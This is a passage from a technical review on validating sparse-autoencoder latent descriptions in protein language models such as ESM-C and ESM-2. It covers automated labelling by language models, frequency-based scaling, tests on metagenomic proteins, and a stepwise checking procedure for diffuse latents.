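The largest set of written descriptions is for a 6-billion-parameter version of ESM-C. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* reports that several GPT-5 agents working together described all 16,384 latents of one autoencoder in 2026. The descriptions fall into 14 categories, of which the largest are structural motifs (3,096 latents), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254). Disorder (1,431) and compositional bias (967) together make up about 15% of the latents. These two categories are good places to look for diffuse latents because both properties can hold over long stretches of a chain.

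Describing every latent is not evidence that the descriptions are accurate. If the agents describe even latents that mix several concepts, we cannot tell from the number of descriptions how many latents are interpretable.

The way the activations are scaled also affects which latents a user notices. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, from the research organisation that released the model, gives the formula

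$$\tilde{a} = \frac{a}{a_{\max}} \times \log\frac{N}{f},$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation in UniRef90, $N$ is the number of proteins there and $f$ is the number in which the latent is active. The second factor, called inverse document frequency, favours rare latents. If the 10,000 invented proteins set this factor, it is 4.6 for A and C but only 0.11 for B, so C's lead over B grows from 18-fold to nearly 800-fold.

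This weighting penalises latents that fire in many proteins, however localised they are. It gives A and C the same factor, while a tryptophan latent would get a low one. Because any non-zero activation counts towards $f$, it also penalises a latent that fires at 0.9 in one family and at 0.05 in 8,900 other proteins. That latent would get the same factor as B, and its value in the family would fall from 4.1 to about 0.09. The scaling is useful for finding distinctive latents, but a latent with a low scaled value may still be informative.

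### Autoencoders with one vector per protein

If the autoencoder receives one vector for the whole protein, each latent has one value per protein, so it is neither localised nor diffuse. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, according to the MIT News article *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The autoencoder expands a protein's pattern over, for example, 480 neurons to about 20,000 latents.

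Claude compared these latents with known facts about each protein, such as its family, function and location in the cell. One description reads, in part, "proteins involved in transmembrane transport of ions or amino acids". The latents most often encoded protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

That result partly reflects the method and the input. The facts Claude used apply to whole proteins, so the comparison could not have found a latent for the third residue of a motif. Also, if the protein's vector is an average over residues, a signal like C's has a value of 0.855 in it and one like A's only 0.006, as in the pooling example. An autoencoder trained on such averages is much more likely to learn C. The prominence of families among its latents is therefore weak evidence about how a residue-level autoencoder would represent families.

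This approach suits a latent like C because both the score and the explanation are about whole proteins. But it can't show whether the evidence comes from two residues or from the entire chain. It also doesn't settle whether a language model's description is right. James Fraser, a biophysicist not involved in the work, raised this doubt in an interview with Lius, in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. "We've got AI interpreting AI", he said, and added that it is very hard to work out directly what the latents reveal.

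### Do explanations hold for unfamiliar proteins?

Researchers can check a description without relying on another model's judgement by testing whether it predicts the latent's behaviour in new kinds of protein. Setlur and colleagues applied the geometric classifiers trained on Swiss-Prot, unchanged, to 50,000 families of metagenomic proteins. These proteins are known only from DNA collected in the environment and often have no database labels.

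The median score was above 0.5 for 169 latents in layer 2, 376 in layer 4 and 420 in layer 6. These are only 2–4% of all latents, although most of the others had weak geometric explanations to begin with. Latent f/8518, for example, fires on a twisted beta-sheet region, and its classifier scored 0.62 on Swiss-Prot and an average of 0.73 on the six metagenomic families where the latent fired. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* tested latents differently, by aligning the structures around their active regions. Of 10,240 latents, 615 (6%) had consistently similar structures in unannotated metagenomic proteins.

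Both tests suit latents that fire on a recognisable piece of structure. Holding out families is more suitable for a latent that fires along the whole chain. The ESM-C enzyme study did something similar for sets of latents. It removed one subclass of enzymes from the training data, trained a classifier on the rest, and tested whether the classifier could assign the missing enzymes to the correct one of seven broad classes. Across 60 subclasses, the classifier was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used only runs of three amino acids and 14.3% for random guessing.

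The comparison with three-residue runs shows how much one can predict without a protein model. But the experiment tests the latents, not their descriptions. To test the descriptions, one could choose latents by their text alone, such as those described as parts of a hydrolase's active site, and check whether they fire more in hydrolases from a subclass that the GPT-5 agents never saw.

### A checking procedure for a diffuse latent

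Suppose a latent fires across most of each protein that activates it, and a language model has described it as "members of family X". The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

1. Compute what trivial rules would score, such as "fires everywhere" and "fires everywhere in proteins of this broad type". Score the choice of proteins separately from the choice of residues, and report the latent's coverage beside both.

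2. Control for length. Compare family members with other proteins of the same length, because a longer chain gives a latent more chances to fire by accident. Kim and Nam (2026), in *SAE-RNA*, who trained autoencoders on a model of RNA, warn that isolated peaks in long sequences may come from noise, from the choice of threshold or from length itself.

3. Control for composition. Match each family member with an unrelated protein that has nearly the same share of each amino acid. If the latent fires as widely in the matched proteins, it is probably responding to composition. The same principle applies to any label that covers much of a sequence. Kim and Nam's latent 2053, for example, has the label "stem helix" because about 55% of its activity falls in stems, the paired parts of an RNA. If stems made up half of the data, that would hardly differ from chance.

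4. Shuffle the residues of each family member and run the protein model again, as in the scrambling test described earlier for disordered regions. A large fall in the latent's activation shows that order matters, but it doesn't confirm the family label, since a shuffled protein is unlike anything the model saw in training. Shuffling only within short windows is a gentler version that keeps the local composition.

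5. Test the description on proteins that its writer did not see. For a family label, use distant relatives and members of similar families. For a general label such as "disordered regions", hold out entire families. Adams and colleagues found both generic and family-specific latents in ESM-2, and a description written from too few families can mistake one for the other.

6. Ablate the latent at every position where it fires, as well as one position at a time. If the family label is right and the model uses the latent, ablation should harm the prediction of hidden residues more in family X than in other proteins. Compare the effect with that of another latent of similar coverage and strength. Setlur and colleagues used a control of this kind when they ablated 200 latents in 947 proteins. Many of the latents changed the geometry of ESM-2's predicted contacts more than control latents of similar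 sparsity did.

7. Repeat the main tests with an autoencoder trained from a different random start, and with one trained on a randomised protein model. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* followed the first part of this advice. It found that ESM-2's latents are more structurally local than those of RITA, a model that reads proteins in one direction, and that the difference held for new autoencoder initialisations and held-out proteins.

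A latent can fail some of these checks and still be informative. For instance, if it fires just as strongly in shuffled proteins, "rich in lysine and glutamate" may be an accurate explanation even though "members of family X" was not. The researcher should then score the new explanation on new proteins, because they used the old ones to come up with it.
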